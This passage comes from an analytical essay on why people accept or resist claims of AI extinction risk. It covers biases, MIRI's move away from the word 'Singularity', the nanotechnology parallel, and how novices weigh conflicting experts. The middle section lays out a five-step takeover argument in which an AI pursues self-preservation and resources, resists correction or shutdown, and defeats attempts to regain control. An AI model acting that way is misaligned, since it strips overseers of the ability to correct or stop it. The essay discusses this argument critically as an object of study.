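In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the distance in two experiments with a total of about 1,900 Americans. Some participants spent about six minutes writing a story with an AI system's help about their own lives after something had gone wrong. In the stories for one experiment, cuts to science funding meant a 14-month wait for a specialist's appointment, and in those for the other, a cyberattack had disabled satellites. Other participants read an expert's story on the same subject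 or used the system to write about something unrelated.

Writing a personal story raised the feeling of closeness more than the expert's story did, by 0.36 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second. An increase of that size would move an average participant to roughly the 64th percentile. The effect on support for related policies varied more. Support rose by 0.54 standard deviations for satellite security but only 0.16 for science funding, and in the science experiment the personal story did not clearly raise support more than the unrelated writing did. The experiments did not cover AI risk, so the effects may not be the same size there. But they show that people can come to feel closer to a problem without changing their minds much about what to do.

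Scope neglect is a failure to care more when there are many more victims. Yudkowsky describes a study in which three groups said how much extra tax they would pay to save birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. In another study, a 600-fold increase in the stated risk from chlorinated drinking water raised the amount people would pay to remove it only fourfold. The usual explanation is that people picture a single victim, such as one exhausted bird covered in oil, and respond to that image.

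If the same holds for AI, someone who hears that a disaster would kill eight billion people may feel little more than if it would kill eight thousand, though this extrapolates from payments for bird nets and clean water. People may also not think of extinction as a very large number of deaths. Yudkowsky suspects that it triggers a different way of thinking, in which people who would never hurt a child say that perhaps humanity doesn't deserve to survive.

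People may also struggle to judge the risk of human extinction because nobody has lived through one. Yudkowsky cites research on flood plains, where residents seemed to treat the worst recent flood as an upper limit on the next one. *Why They Disagree* found six speakers who blamed complacency and denial for delays in AI safety work, partly because no catastrophe has happened yet. This is the speakers' opinion of other people, not a measurement of public attitudes.

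### A scale that stops at Einstein

Yudkowsky and Bostrom have suggested that people picture intelligence as a line running from a dull person to a brilliant one. On that line, the cleverest possible machine is something like Einstein, and because Einstein did not take over the world, the claim that a machine could do so seems absurd. They propose a longer line that includes mice and chimpanzees and places the dullest and most brilliant humans close together. A machine that took years to reach the human range might pass through it quickly and keep going.

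This is a thought experiment, and neither of them tested whether people picture intelligence this way. That picture would fit the finding that 61% of Americans thought AI would keep improving but never surpass human intelligence, although those respondents may have had other reasons. Drawing the longer line also means assuming some of what the AI risk argument has to prove, namely that intelligence is a single quantity and that more of it brings more power. Humans dominate chimpanzees partly because humans can talk, cooperate and pass on what they learn, and a listener who has seen intelligent people lose elections has some reason to doubt that intelligence is enough.

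### When resistance is reasonable

So far the explanations have treated doubt as something that goes wrong in the doubter's head. But a person who reasons well may also resist the claim. An old rule holds that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and probability theory gives it a precise form:

new odds = old odds × how much likelier the evidence is if the claim is true

Suppose a listener gives AI extinction a 1% chance, which is odds of 1 to 99. She then hears an argument that she would be ten times as likely to hear if the claim were true as if it were false. Her new odds are 10 to 99, or a chance of about 9%. She has responded correctly to strong evidence and still thinks the claim is probably false.

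Most of the disagreement is then about the starting figure, which depends on what the listener compares the claim with. A figure of 1% may be too high if the comparison is with earlier prophecies of the end of the world, all of which have failed, and far too low if it is with forecasts that machines would overtake people at a particular task. The failed prophecies are some evidence about the sort of people who make them, but they are weaker evidence than they look, because anyone alive to examine the record will find that every forecast of extinction has failed, however great the danger was.

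Doubters can be overconfident too. In a study that Yudkowsky describes, people said which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. They were right 81% of the time when they gave odds of a thousand to one, and 90% of the time when they gave odds of a million to one or more. Someone who calls human extinction from AI absurd, meaning that it has almost no chance of happening, is claiming a certainty that people seldom justify even on questions with known answers.

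Another objection is about the length of the argument. Michael Shermer, founder of the Skeptics Society, whom Yampolskiy quotes, says that doomsday scenarios depend on "a long sequence of if-then contingencies" and that a failure at any point would prevent the disaster. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, lay out the argument in a form that suits this objection. In short:

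1. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want an AI system to do.
2. The system adopts useful intermediate goals, such as staying switched on and gaining resources.
3. It improves itself until it is far more intelligent than people.
4. It resists when they try to correct it or shut it down.
5. It can defeat every attempt to regain control.

If each of the five steps has an 80% chance, the chance that all five happen is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. At 60% each, it is about 8%. Shermer is right that it is a mistake to accept the conclusion as likely just because each step sounds likely. But a 33% chance of extinction would still be appalling. The objection makes the risk small only if several of the steps are doubtful.

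Multiplying the figures gives the right total only if each one is the chance of that step given that the earlier steps have happened. People often forget this and judge the steps separately, even though they may be correlated. A system that already has the goal of staying switched on (step 2) will very probably resist a shutdown (step 4), and one that is far more intelligent than people (step 3) will probably be hard to stop (step 5). If steps 4 and 5 each have a 95% chance once the earlier steps have happened, the total rises from 33% to 46%. Correlation can also lower the total. A system that starts hoarding resources may frighten people into taking precautions, and if these cut steps 4 and 5 to 50% each, the total falls to 13%.

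Defenders of the argument can also reply that AI could cause extinction in more than one way. Swoboda and colleagues separate the danger of misaligned goals from the danger of accident and misuse, such as someone using AI to design a pathogen. If each had a 33% chance of causing extinction and the two were independent, the chance that at least one would do so is 55%. They aren't fully independent, since both get more likely as AI becomes more capable, so the combined chance would probably be lower.

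The last reason people resist these claims applies even when they can't find a flaw in the argument. Alexander uses the term "epistemic learned helplessness" for people's refusal to be moved by any argument in a field where they know they can't tell good arguments from bad ones. Suppose a person meets a hundred alarming arguments in her lifetime that she cannot fault, and five of them are right. Her failure to find a flaw in an argument is then poor evidence that there isn't one. If she gave up her job or her savings each time, she would usually be doing so because of a bad argument.

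This is a sensible policy for someone in her position, but it means she will also ignore the five arguments that are right. The policy gives her a reason not to act on an argument, which is different from a reason to think it false. Alexander's example of the man who won't think about evolution shows how easily people confuse the two.

### When vivid stories make danger seem likelier

Some of the same research suggests that people could find AI extinction too believable. The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of thinking two things are more likely to be true together than one of them is alone. In the best-known example, which Yudkowsky retells, Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had joined anti-nuclear protests. Of 88 students, 89% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. They could not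 be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The added detail made the description sound more like Linda, and the students seem to have judged probability by resemblance.

Professional forecasters made the same mistake in the early 1980s. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group gave significantly higher estimates for the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that such a suspension would follow.

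A detailed story in which AI kills everyone, involving a company, a laboratory accident and a virus, may therefore convince more people than the bare claim that AI could kill everyone, although each detail makes the story less likely to come true. Detailed reassurances can mislead in the same way. Yudkowsky warns against arguing that a danger is under control because of A, B, C, D and E when the failure of any one of them would be fatal.

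In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and her colleagues gave AI researchers different versions of a question about extinction. The median answer was 5% for the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similar loss of power, and 10% for the chance that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more probable. The researchers seem to have committed the conjunction fallacy, finding the outcome easier to believe when it came with an explanation. But different people answered each version, and respondents tend to choose round numbers, so a modest difference in opinion could move the median from 5% to 10%.

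Yudkowsky also reports that people judge the risks and benefits of a technology partly by whether they like it. In experiments, subjects who learned about the benefits of a technology such as nuclear power then thought it less risky, although they had heard nothing new about the risks. Yudkowsky admits that AI gave him "not the least anxiety" when he expected the most from it. The same effect should make people who dislike AI think it riskier, and by 2026 more than half of Americans expected it to do more harm than good in their daily lives.

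People can therefore find a bias to explain away almost any opinion about superintelligence. Yudkowsky warned his readers that knowing about biases could make them worse thinkers if they looked for biases only in their opponents. He cited experiments on gun control and affirmative action in which politically knowledgeable students were more likely to argue away evidence they disliked. Attributing a critic's doubts about AI risk to exponential growth bias does not address the criticism itself.

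### Agreement that carries little weight

The absurdity heuristic doesn't explain American public opinion very well. People who find a claim absurd should reject it in a poll, but between a quarter and three-quarters of respondents accept some version of the claims about superintelligence. The heuristic may better explain the reactions of the critics Yampolskiy quotes, though they may instead have examined the argument and found it bad. Exponential growth bias doesn't explain the pattern either, since it affects when people expect superintelligence, not how much they care about it.

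Psychological distance, scope neglect and the lack of a precedent are better explanations, because people can be subject to all three and still say yes to a pollster. Harvard students show the same pattern as the wider public. Kestin and Soares cite a 2024 survey in which about 40% of undergraduates agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Yet when students described their biggest concerns in their own words in the *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024), 44 answers were about losing jobs, a close and familiar concern for students about to look for work, and only 9 were about extinction.

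Epistemic learned helplessness also fits. A person may find the argument convincing as far as she can follow it, say so to a pollster, and sensibly decline to change how she lives or votes because of it. Or she may just be agreeing with a plausible sentence, which takes no special theory about AI to explain. If distance is the obstacle, a story that brings the danger into people's own lives should make them give it more weight. If instead people are holding back because they can't check the argument, the story should have little effect, and the judgement of someone they trust to check it should have more.

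## How AI risk researchers distanced themselves from the Singularity movement

Until 2013, the organisation best known for warning about superintelligence was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and a newcomer could easily assume that its staff believed whatever Kurzweil believed. An argument can thus get a bad reputation from the other beliefs of people associated with it, and its supporters may then try to distance themselves from those people.

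Sociologists call this boundary-work. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, used the term for the way scientists separate science from other activities. He argued that this brings them intellectual authority and careers, denies both to people they regard as pseudoscientists, and protects research from political interference. Scientists who benefit from drawing a boundary may still be right about the people they exclude, as astronomers are about astrologers.

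### A shared name and a shared stage

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000, according to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum. It shared more than a name with the Singularity movement. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) quotes a 1996 essay in which Yudkowsky reasoned that machines as intelligent as people would double their own speed after two years, then after one year, then after six months, and so on, with the intervals adding up to four years. He expected a Singularity by 2021, but later marked the essay "obsolete" and gave up the estimate. The institute also ran the Singularity Summits, conferences that Kurzweil had helped to found, where people who feared superintelligence spoke alongside people who looked forward to it.

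Outsiders often compared the movement to a religion. "The rapture of the nerds" became a common joke about the Singularity, referring to the belief of some evangelical Christians that God will lift believers to heaven before the end of the world. In *Thought Experiments*, an interview with Kurzweil, Doctorow could not tell "whether the Singularity is a technical belief system or a spiritual one". Popular Science's *The End Is A.I.* called the Singularity science fiction's "Faith-Based Initiative".

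Scholars of religion took the comparison more seriously. Cole-Turner (2012), a theologian, compared Singularity beliefs with popular Christian ideas of the future, including those of Hal Lindsey, a best-selling evangelical writer on the end of the world. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, summarize Geraci's earlier work on what he calls "Apocalyptic AI", whose main authors were Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. Geraci found that it has the same structure as ancient Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world:

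1. Reality divides into two parts, in this case mind and body, or software and hardware.
2. Believers feel out of place in the present world, because brains learn slowly and bodies die.
3. A glorious new world will replace it, made of computation and spreading across the universe.
4. People will enter that world by uploading their minds into machines.

None of these is a step in the AI risk argument, which includes no promise of a glorious new world and would be just as strong if mind uploading were impossible. But the argument does end in catastrophe, as apocalyptic writing does, and a casual listener may notice little else.

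A forecast's resemblance to religion can matter to someone who is relying on other people's judgement, even though it can't make the forecast false. If many believers accept the Singularity because they are afraid of dying, their belief is poor evidence that it will happen. This suspicion applies less to people who expect a superintelligence to kill them, because fear of dying is less likely to explain their belief.

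Some philosophers more directly accused believers in the Singularity of fideism, which means holding by faith what they ought to support with argument or evidence. Vinge replied that pure reasoning from certain premises is of little use outside mathematics, and that planned experiments are seldom possible when the question is what engineers will invent. He said planners have to consider several scenarios and watch for signs of each. He did not mind if some people involved had a little faith, since entrepreneurs need it too. His reply is a good defence of studying the Singularity as one possibility, but not of predicting the year it will happen.

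### How academics reacted

In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society, set up a panel of prominent researchers to consider the long-term future of AI. AAAI asked the panel to address "the myths and potential realities" behind people's anxieties. The members met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed the dangers of genetic engineering in 1975. The panel's chairs published an interim report in August 2009, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009).

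The panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. It suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable, but its interim report did not include that explanation. The panel attributed these ideas to futurists and science-fiction authors, and placed Kurzweil's utopia and films about rebellious robots at opposite ends of popular opinion. It did not separately present the argument that a capable machine might simply have the wrong goals, so its doubts about the movement covered that argument too.

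This was boundary-work, but the panel still treated part of the subject as legitimate research. It thought more research on "understanding and verifying the range of behaviors of complex computational systems" would be valuable for avoiding unexpected outcomes. Much of what researchers now call AI safety would fit that description. Some members also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and technical work on how likely one was.

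Chalmers, who is best known for his work on consciousness, responded very differently. An invitation to speak at the 2009 Singularity Summit prompted him to write a long paper on the subject. Chalmers observed that discussion of the Singularity had taken place mostly on internet forums, in popular books and at the institute's workshops, and suggested that its "highly speculative flavor" might have put academics off. He thought their resistance was a shame. His remedy was to state the argument so plainly that an opponent would have to say which premise was wrong:

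1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person, before long.
2. If there is, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any person.
3. If there is, there will soon be superintelligence.

Each premise of Chalmers's argument holds only "absent defeaters", by which he meant disasters, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention. He defined "before long" as within centuries and "soon" as within decades, and pointed out that a timescale of centuries made the prediction conservative rather than radical. He would have been surprised by human-level AI within thirty years, though he thought it more likely than not by 2100. He kept Good's mechanism but dropped Kurzweil's timetable, the part critics found easiest to mock.

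A critic had complained that Chalmers, in one of his talks, just announced his premises and left everyone else to disprove them. His paper does argue for them. For the first premise, for example, it argues that the brain is a machine, that people will one day be able to emulate it closely, and that such an emulation would be an AI. Anyone who doubts one of those claims can still reject the conclusion, but they can say which claim they dispute.

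The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published two special issues on the debate, and Chalmers responded to 26 contributions in *The Singularity: A Reply*. Awret's introduction to the first issue lists the philosopher Daniel Dennett, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber and Kurzweil among the contributors. In December 2012, before the Singularity Institute changed its name, *The Singularity Overview and Framework* (2012), a post on a philosophy blog, asked why the subject should attract derision and pointed to researchers at Oxford and a new centre at Cambridge that were taking it seriously.

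### A new name and a new vocabulary

In December 2012 Singularity University, a Californian company that Kurzweil had co-founded to run courses on new technology, acquired the Singularity Summit. The institute agreed at the same time to change its name, so that people would not confuse the two organisations, and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2013). It had also done market research, in which researchers said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". They advised it to choose a general name in case its activities changed. In its announcement, MIRI gave the Stanford AI Laboratory and the Santa Fe Institute as examples of sensible names.

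The institute did not say in its announcement that the old name had damaged its credibility. Some readers of forums close to the institute suspected that it had, and the researchers' dislike of a partisan name also suggests this. But the researchers were complaining about where they would be willing to work, and they may not have objected to the argument itself.

The Singularity Institute changed its activities as well as its name. It had passed its training in rational thinking to a separate organisation and given up the Summit, so only research remained. This left the conference and the word "Singularity" to Kurzweil's side of the movement. In February 2013 the renamed institute said its new website reflected a shift away from "movement-building". *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* reports that over the next two years the institute cut back its public outreach and concentrated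 on mathematical work, and that its director, Luke Muehlhauser, built relationships with AI researchers. In June 2015 Soares, the new director, described the institute's subject as "long-term AI safety".

Unlike MIRI, Bostrom explained why he avoided the word "singularity". He wrote in *Superintelligence* that it had acquired "techno-utopian connotations", most of which had nothing to do with his argument, and that he would use more precise terms. The book sold well, and both Musk and Gates recommended it.

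Reviewers of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* disputed its reasoning. In the *New York Review of Books*, the philosopher John Searle objected that computers have no consciousness and therefore no motives, so a superintelligent machine could not set out to kill anyone. Chalmers had already set aside Searle's earlier objections by judging machines only by what they do, and Carlsmith later did the same. The computer scientist Ernest Davis made a stronger objection, that Bostrom assumed too easily that more intelligence brings more power and exaggerated how hard it would be to give a machine acceptable ethics. Both critics would have raised the same objections if Bostrom had called the event a Singularity.

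In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers from universities and companies to Puerto Rico to meet people who worried about superintelligence. An open letter published that month called for research on how to gain the benefits of AI "while avoiding potential pitfalls", and thousands of people signed it, including many leading AI researchers. The letter mentioned neither the Singularity nor human extinction, and few people could have disagreed with it. The signatures therefore show that research on AI safety had become respectable, but not how many of the signatories thought AI might end human life.

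### Whether the new words made the difference

Bart Selman, who had co-chaired the AAAI panel, is the best witness to what happened among AI researchers. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from some years later, he recalls that the warnings had come from outside the field and had struck the panel as too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". Five years on, a good fraction of researchers had changed their minds about how urgent the matter was. His account differs from the simpler explanation that academics began to listen once advocates dropped the embarrassing word "Singularity".

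His main explanation is that machines had begun to see and hear. For more than fifty years, researchers had developed planning and reasoning methods on the assumption that something else would supply a machine with information about its surroundings. He says that even Stanley, a driverless car from 2005, "drove around 'blind'". Once perception worked, all the older methods became useful in the real world. He also mentions a huge increase in computing power and data, and commercial engineering teams larger than any the field had seen. He does not mention new terminology or a new argument for the danger. The changes he describes explain why researchers thought powerful AI was closer, and a listener who had dismissed the risk because the machines seemed centuries away would then have had a good reason to reconsider.

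This is one man's recollection, but other evidence fits it. The panel had rejected a "large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems" in those words, so removing the word "singularity" would not have persuaded its members. Chalmers's paper had the word in its title and still drew 26 responses. Selman's own slides recommend "Friendly AI by design", using a term that Yudkowsky had coined and the institute had promoted for years. By then, a computer science professor could use some of the movement's vocabulary in front of his colleagues without apparent embarrassment.

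The neutral names may still have helped organisations recruit recognised experts. If researchers avoid an organisation because its name embarrasses them, it will employ fewer such experts, which gives outsiders a better reason to doubt it. A neutral name could gradually break this cycle even if it never changed anyone's opinion of the argument. The only direct evidence for this effect is MIRI's market research, and MIRI did not publish how many people it asked.

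The new name, the contacts with researchers, Bostrom's book and the advances in machine perception all came within a few years, so nobody can properly separate their effects. Progress in AI probably did most to change researchers' minds, since it was the only one of these changes that gave them new information. The renaming's effect on wider public opinion is unknown, and most people had probably never heard of the institute under either name.

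### What happened to nanotechnology

Nanotechnology is a partial comparison, because scientists in that field changed which ideas counted as legitimate science while the feared machines remained as hypothetical as before. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer K. Eric Drexler described tiny machines that would build things atom by atom and copy themselves. He promised great wealth, much longer or even endless life, and settlements in space. He also warned that if the copying got out of control, the machines could consume everything on Earth and leave it covered in "gray goo". MIT Technology Review called him the field's "foremost evangelist". Like the Singularity writers, he described both paradise and extinction in the same book, and the Foresight Institute, which he founded with his wife Christine Peterson, also took an interest in AI and life extension.

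In *Rage against Self-replicating Machines*, Granqvist and Laurila (2011) traced the field of nanotechnology in the United States from 1986 to 2005, using interviews, the Foresight Institute's newsletters, congressional hearings and hundreds of news stories. The few scientists who had heard of Drexler's ideas in the early years thought they were science fiction, but liked his term "nanotechnology". From 1987, some of them used it for any work at a scale of roughly 0.1 to 100 nanometres. This definition included much of ordinary physics and chemistry but left out self-replicating machines.

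The scientists rejected the futurists' machines but kept their enthusiasm. Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist whom Drexler's work had inspired, told Congress in 1999 that nanotechnology would bring a "golden new era". A physicist told Granqvist and Laurila that researchers had gone in for "hyping way beyond Drexler" to win a major funding programme, which they got in 2000 when the government launched the National Nanotechnology Initiative. In this case the boundary separated scientists from an outsider, though both had hyped the technology.

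Drexler's exclusion soon became official in the 2003 law on nanotechnology research. Keiper (2005) reports that an early version called for a study of molecular manufacturing, Drexler's name for building with atomic precision. The final version specified "molecular self-assembly" instead. According to Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT*, an industry representative said that neither scientists nor Congress had wanted to play with "Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions". Foresight Institute's *Let the nanotech wars begin* adds that the National Nanotechnology Initiative considered his ideas "too far out" even for a feasibility study. Drexler founded the Foresight Institute, so these accounts are hardly neutral, but the change in the law is a matter of record.

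Critics did have technical objections. Smalley argued that the arms of such a machine would be made of atoms themselves, and so would be too thick and sticky to place single atoms precisely. He and Drexler debated this in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003. The New Atlantis (2004) claimed that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler, which Smalley would have disputed. Kaplan and Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, place some of the responsibility on such magazines, which drew an audience by turning a complicated set of uncertainties into two irreconcilable positions.

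In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) still thought it would have been irresponsible to describe the benefits of nanotechnology without the dangers, but he wished he had given "gray goo" a less catchy name. He thought the scenario would have attracted less attention if he had called it "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication". He would also have talked sooner about factories the size of a desktop printer, and no more mobile than one, instead of swarms. He now considered gray goo an obsolete distraction because systems that do not copy themselves would be simpler and more efficient, though he noted that no physical law rules it out. He complained that scientists had been so anxious to escape the association with gray goo that they had denied his original ideas as well.

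The phrase "grey goo" had made the danger of self-replicating nanomachines famous but also easy to dismiss. Changing the substance of his proposals did little for Drexler's reputation. By his account, studies of molecular manufacturing had begun to abandon small self-replicating machines more than ten years before 2003, yet critics that year were still attacking his work as science fiction. The people who warned of danger from AI moved away from the word "Singularity" but kept their argument. Advances in AI then made that argument harder to ignore, while nanotechnology did not advance in a way that helped Drexler.

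The comparison has limits, because American funding politics may explain more of Drexler's exclusion than the words "gray goo" do. The physicist Richard Jones, replying in The New Atlantis, estimated that only a quarter to a third of the world's nanotechnology was being done in the United States, and said that researchers elsewhere did not much care about the quarrel.

### The word comes back

The heads of AI companies began talking about the Singularity after AI risk researchers had stopped. In June 2025 Altman published an essay called *The Gentle Singularity*, in which he wrote that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". He forecast rapid scientific progress and growing abundance, and said the problem of making AI systems do what people want remained unsolved. In January 2026 Musk announced on X that people had entered the Singularity. Altman and Clark said much the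 same later that year.

Gieryn's account suggests why the word "Singularity" no longer embarrasses AI executives. MIRI needed the respect of university researchers, so it imitated the names of university laboratories. Executives whose companies sell working AI systems get their authority from those systems and have less need to sound like academics. But people who hear the same few men promise abundance, announce the Singularity and warn of catastrophe have good reason to think these are parts of a single belief, the impression Bostrom had tried to remove.

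Politicians and technology executives have also adopted Bostrom's preferred term, "superintelligence". In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", and in October Trump named the head of a "Super Intelligence Force". The accord deals with internal controls and outside auditors, which would be useful for AI systems far less capable than the ones Bostrom described. The term seems to be turning into a grand name for advanced AI in general, much as "nanotechnology" came to cover ordinary chemistry at a small scale. Not every government has adopted it. When the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China that September, China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement.

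## Who counts as an expert on AI risk, and what pseudo-experts do to the others

Someone who can't check the AI risk argument has to rely on people who can, and those people disagree enormously. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts two computer scientists with long careers in AI. Yampolskiy has put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks, has put it below 1%. They can't both be judging the evidence well, and a listener who knows no computer science can't tell from their degrees who is wrong.

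The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can choose between two experts who contradict each other without becoming an expert herself. He defined an expert as someone who has far more true beliefs about a subject than most people do and can use them to answer new questions. Someone who is merely believed to have this knowledge is a "reputational" expert. If nearly everyone has many false beliefs about a subject, avoiding a few of them doesn't make someone an expert. So someone may have thought about human extinction from AI more carefully than almost anyone and still know too little to count. The subject may not yet have any experts in Goldman's sense.

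### Five kinds of evidence about experts

Goldman suggested five things a novice could look at:

- the arguments that each expert gives
- how many other experts agree
- what people who are qualified to judge experts think of them, including their formal credentials
- their interests and biases
- their track records

These work reasonably well for choosing a doctor, but on AI extinction each of them runs into trouble.

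A novice can't judge an argument whose premises she can't check. Goldman thought she could still watch the experts debate and notice if one kept answering objections that the other could not. But people who have argued about superintelligence for twenty years have a reply ready for every common objection, whether or not the reply is good. A biologist new to the subject may stumble when she debates them on a television panel, even on a point where she is right.

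Counting the experts on each side works only if they reached their views at least partly on their own. Goldman imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he says. Once we know what the guru thinks, his followers' agreement adds no evidence. Coady replied in *When experts disagree* that this principle is not true in general and that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. It could fail, for example, if the followers chose their guru carefully, since someone whom many people carefully choose to follow is more likely to be right. AI researchers fall somewhere between followers and independent witnesses. Some people join AI companies because they already fear superintelligence, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement among strangers. University researchers who dismiss the danger also learn from one another.

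Credentials certify knowledge that examiners could test. A doctorate in machine learning shows that other specialists approved the holder's work in the field. No university can examine a candidate in the same way on how AI could cause extinction, because the examiners don't know the answers either.

Judging experts by their interests is no easier, because people on every side have something at stake. Company staff may own shares, and critics have books to sell and reputations to protect. According to the industry newsletter Big Technology, employees who speak out can also get podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups, though this doesn't invalidate their warnings.

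Goldman used the example of an eclipse to show how a track record helps. A novice can't follow the astronomer's calculation, but a novice can look at the sky on the predicted day. Nobody could check a forecast of human extinction this way, because nobody would be left if it came true. A novice can check nearer forecasts about what AI would be able to do, as the blogger Scott Alexander does in his dispute with the psychologist Steven Pinker. In 2022 AI models could not reliably work out how many trophies were on a table that held two after someone added a third. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander recalls that he expected larger models to solve such problems, that Pinker guessed they would not, and that GPT-4 then could. Alexander chose these examples for a letter written to embarrass Pinker, so they are hardly a fair sample of either man's forecasts. Even a fair sample would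 only show who was better at predicting capabilities, and the AI risk argument also depends on what goals a machine would have and whether people could stop it.

Using all five kinds of evidence well also takes some of the expertise a novice lacks. She has to know which objections matter, which credentials are relevant and which forecasts were difficult.

### A question that belongs to no single field

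In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne described experts who judge questions outside their field without the necessary evidence or skills. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, a chemist with two Nobel Prizes who promoted huge doses of vitamin C to treat disease. Ballantyne also pointed out that some questions need evidence from several fields, so nobody can answer them alone without trespassing.

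AI extinction is one of those questions. Judging whether anyone could build a superintelligence takes knowledge of machine learning. Judging whether it could kill everyone, and whether people would stop it first, takes knowledge of biology, computer security and politics. The people whom journalists and audiences treat as experts mostly know one part of this:

| Group | What they are best placed to judge | What they often know little about |
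|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers | How current systems work and how to improve them | The research on AI safety |
| AI safety researchers | Whether training gives a system the goals people intended | Epidemics, infrastructure and war |
| AI company staff | Unreleased models and the pace of work inside their company | How the rest of society would respond |
| Philosophers | Whether the conclusion follows from the premises | Whether the technical premises are true |
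| Celebrities | The field that made them famous | Every step of the argument |
| Self-taught writers | Whatever they have studied | Gaps that a teacher or examiner would have found |
| Online commentators | Impossible to tell without knowing who they are | Impossible to tell |

Many individuals know more than their row suggests, and some belong in several rows.

Yampolskiy calls most AI researchers the "wrong experts" on safety. He argues that someone can know everything about cement without knowing where a building's emergency exits should go. The same objection applies to many safety researchers. According to Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*, Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry, thinks that most insiders who predict extinction know very little about the fields in which they imagine it starting. For example, an alignment researcher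 would need to know about epidemics to judge whether AI could design a disease that kills everyone.

People who are hopeful about AI also make claims outside their expertise. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Ball (2026) gives the example of Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, who forecast that AI could eliminate all disease in a decade or so. Hassabis won a Nobel Prize for an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, but Ball reports that the forecast dismays drug developers.

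It therefore makes more sense to ask whether someone is a pseudo-expert on a particular claim than in general. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, is an expert on how they learn. He also suspects that today's AI is conscious, but very few cognitive scientists agree, according to the British magazine Prospect. A listener who has just heard him explain neural networks may not notice when he moves on to a question where his prize is much weaker evidence of expertise.

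### What surveys of AI researchers show

Field, who was on a fellowship in AI safety at Cambridge, asked AI experts how well they knew the safety literature. The survey went to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. To qualify, they needed only graduate-level courses in machine learning or a year's professional experience, so some were experts only in a loose sense. About two-thirds were academics. Safety researchers made up 9%, or about ten people at most, and most of them came from the same fellowship as Field.

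Many respondents did not know basic AI safety terms such as "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would all find it useful to preserve themselves and gain resources. In the survey, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, while 21% knew it well or fairly well. The paper's abstract wrongly states that only 21% had heard of it. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), an unsigned article, repeats the error, so its readers will think AI researchers know less about safety than they do. About four in ten respondents were also unfamiliar with two specialist terms from machine learning itself, so part of the result may be that researchers mainly know their own specialties.

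Respondents who were familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to think that people overstate the catastrophic risks of AI. The correlation was −0.23, which means that differences in familiarity account for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. Field calls the link strong, but in a sample this small the true correlation could be anywhere from almost zero to about −0.4. The differences were larger on some individual questions. Among respondents who knew little about "scalable oversight", which means methods for supervising systems more capable than people, 41% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 15% of those who knew more about it.

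Field suggests that some researchers are sceptical because they haven't read the safety literature. But the causation could also run the other way, because people who worry about AI are more likely to read about AI safety than people who think the worry is nonsense. People who know a lot of theology are probably more religious than average, but this doesn't show that atheists would believe in God if they read more theology. A survey that measures knowledge and concern at the same time can't separate these explanations.

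A small experiment in the same survey gives a little more evidence. Each respondent read one of four passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention existential risk. The warnings did not clearly change opinions, and respondents reacted similarly to all four passages. If ignorance were the main obstacle, we might expect the warnings to have made some difference. But only 87 people reached the experiment, about 22 per passage, and a few minutes of reading can't teach someone the literature.

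One respondent complained that the passage "smells strongly" of the thinking in Kurzweil's books. This is only one comment, but it shows an AI expert using Kurzweil's reputation as a reason to distrust another author.

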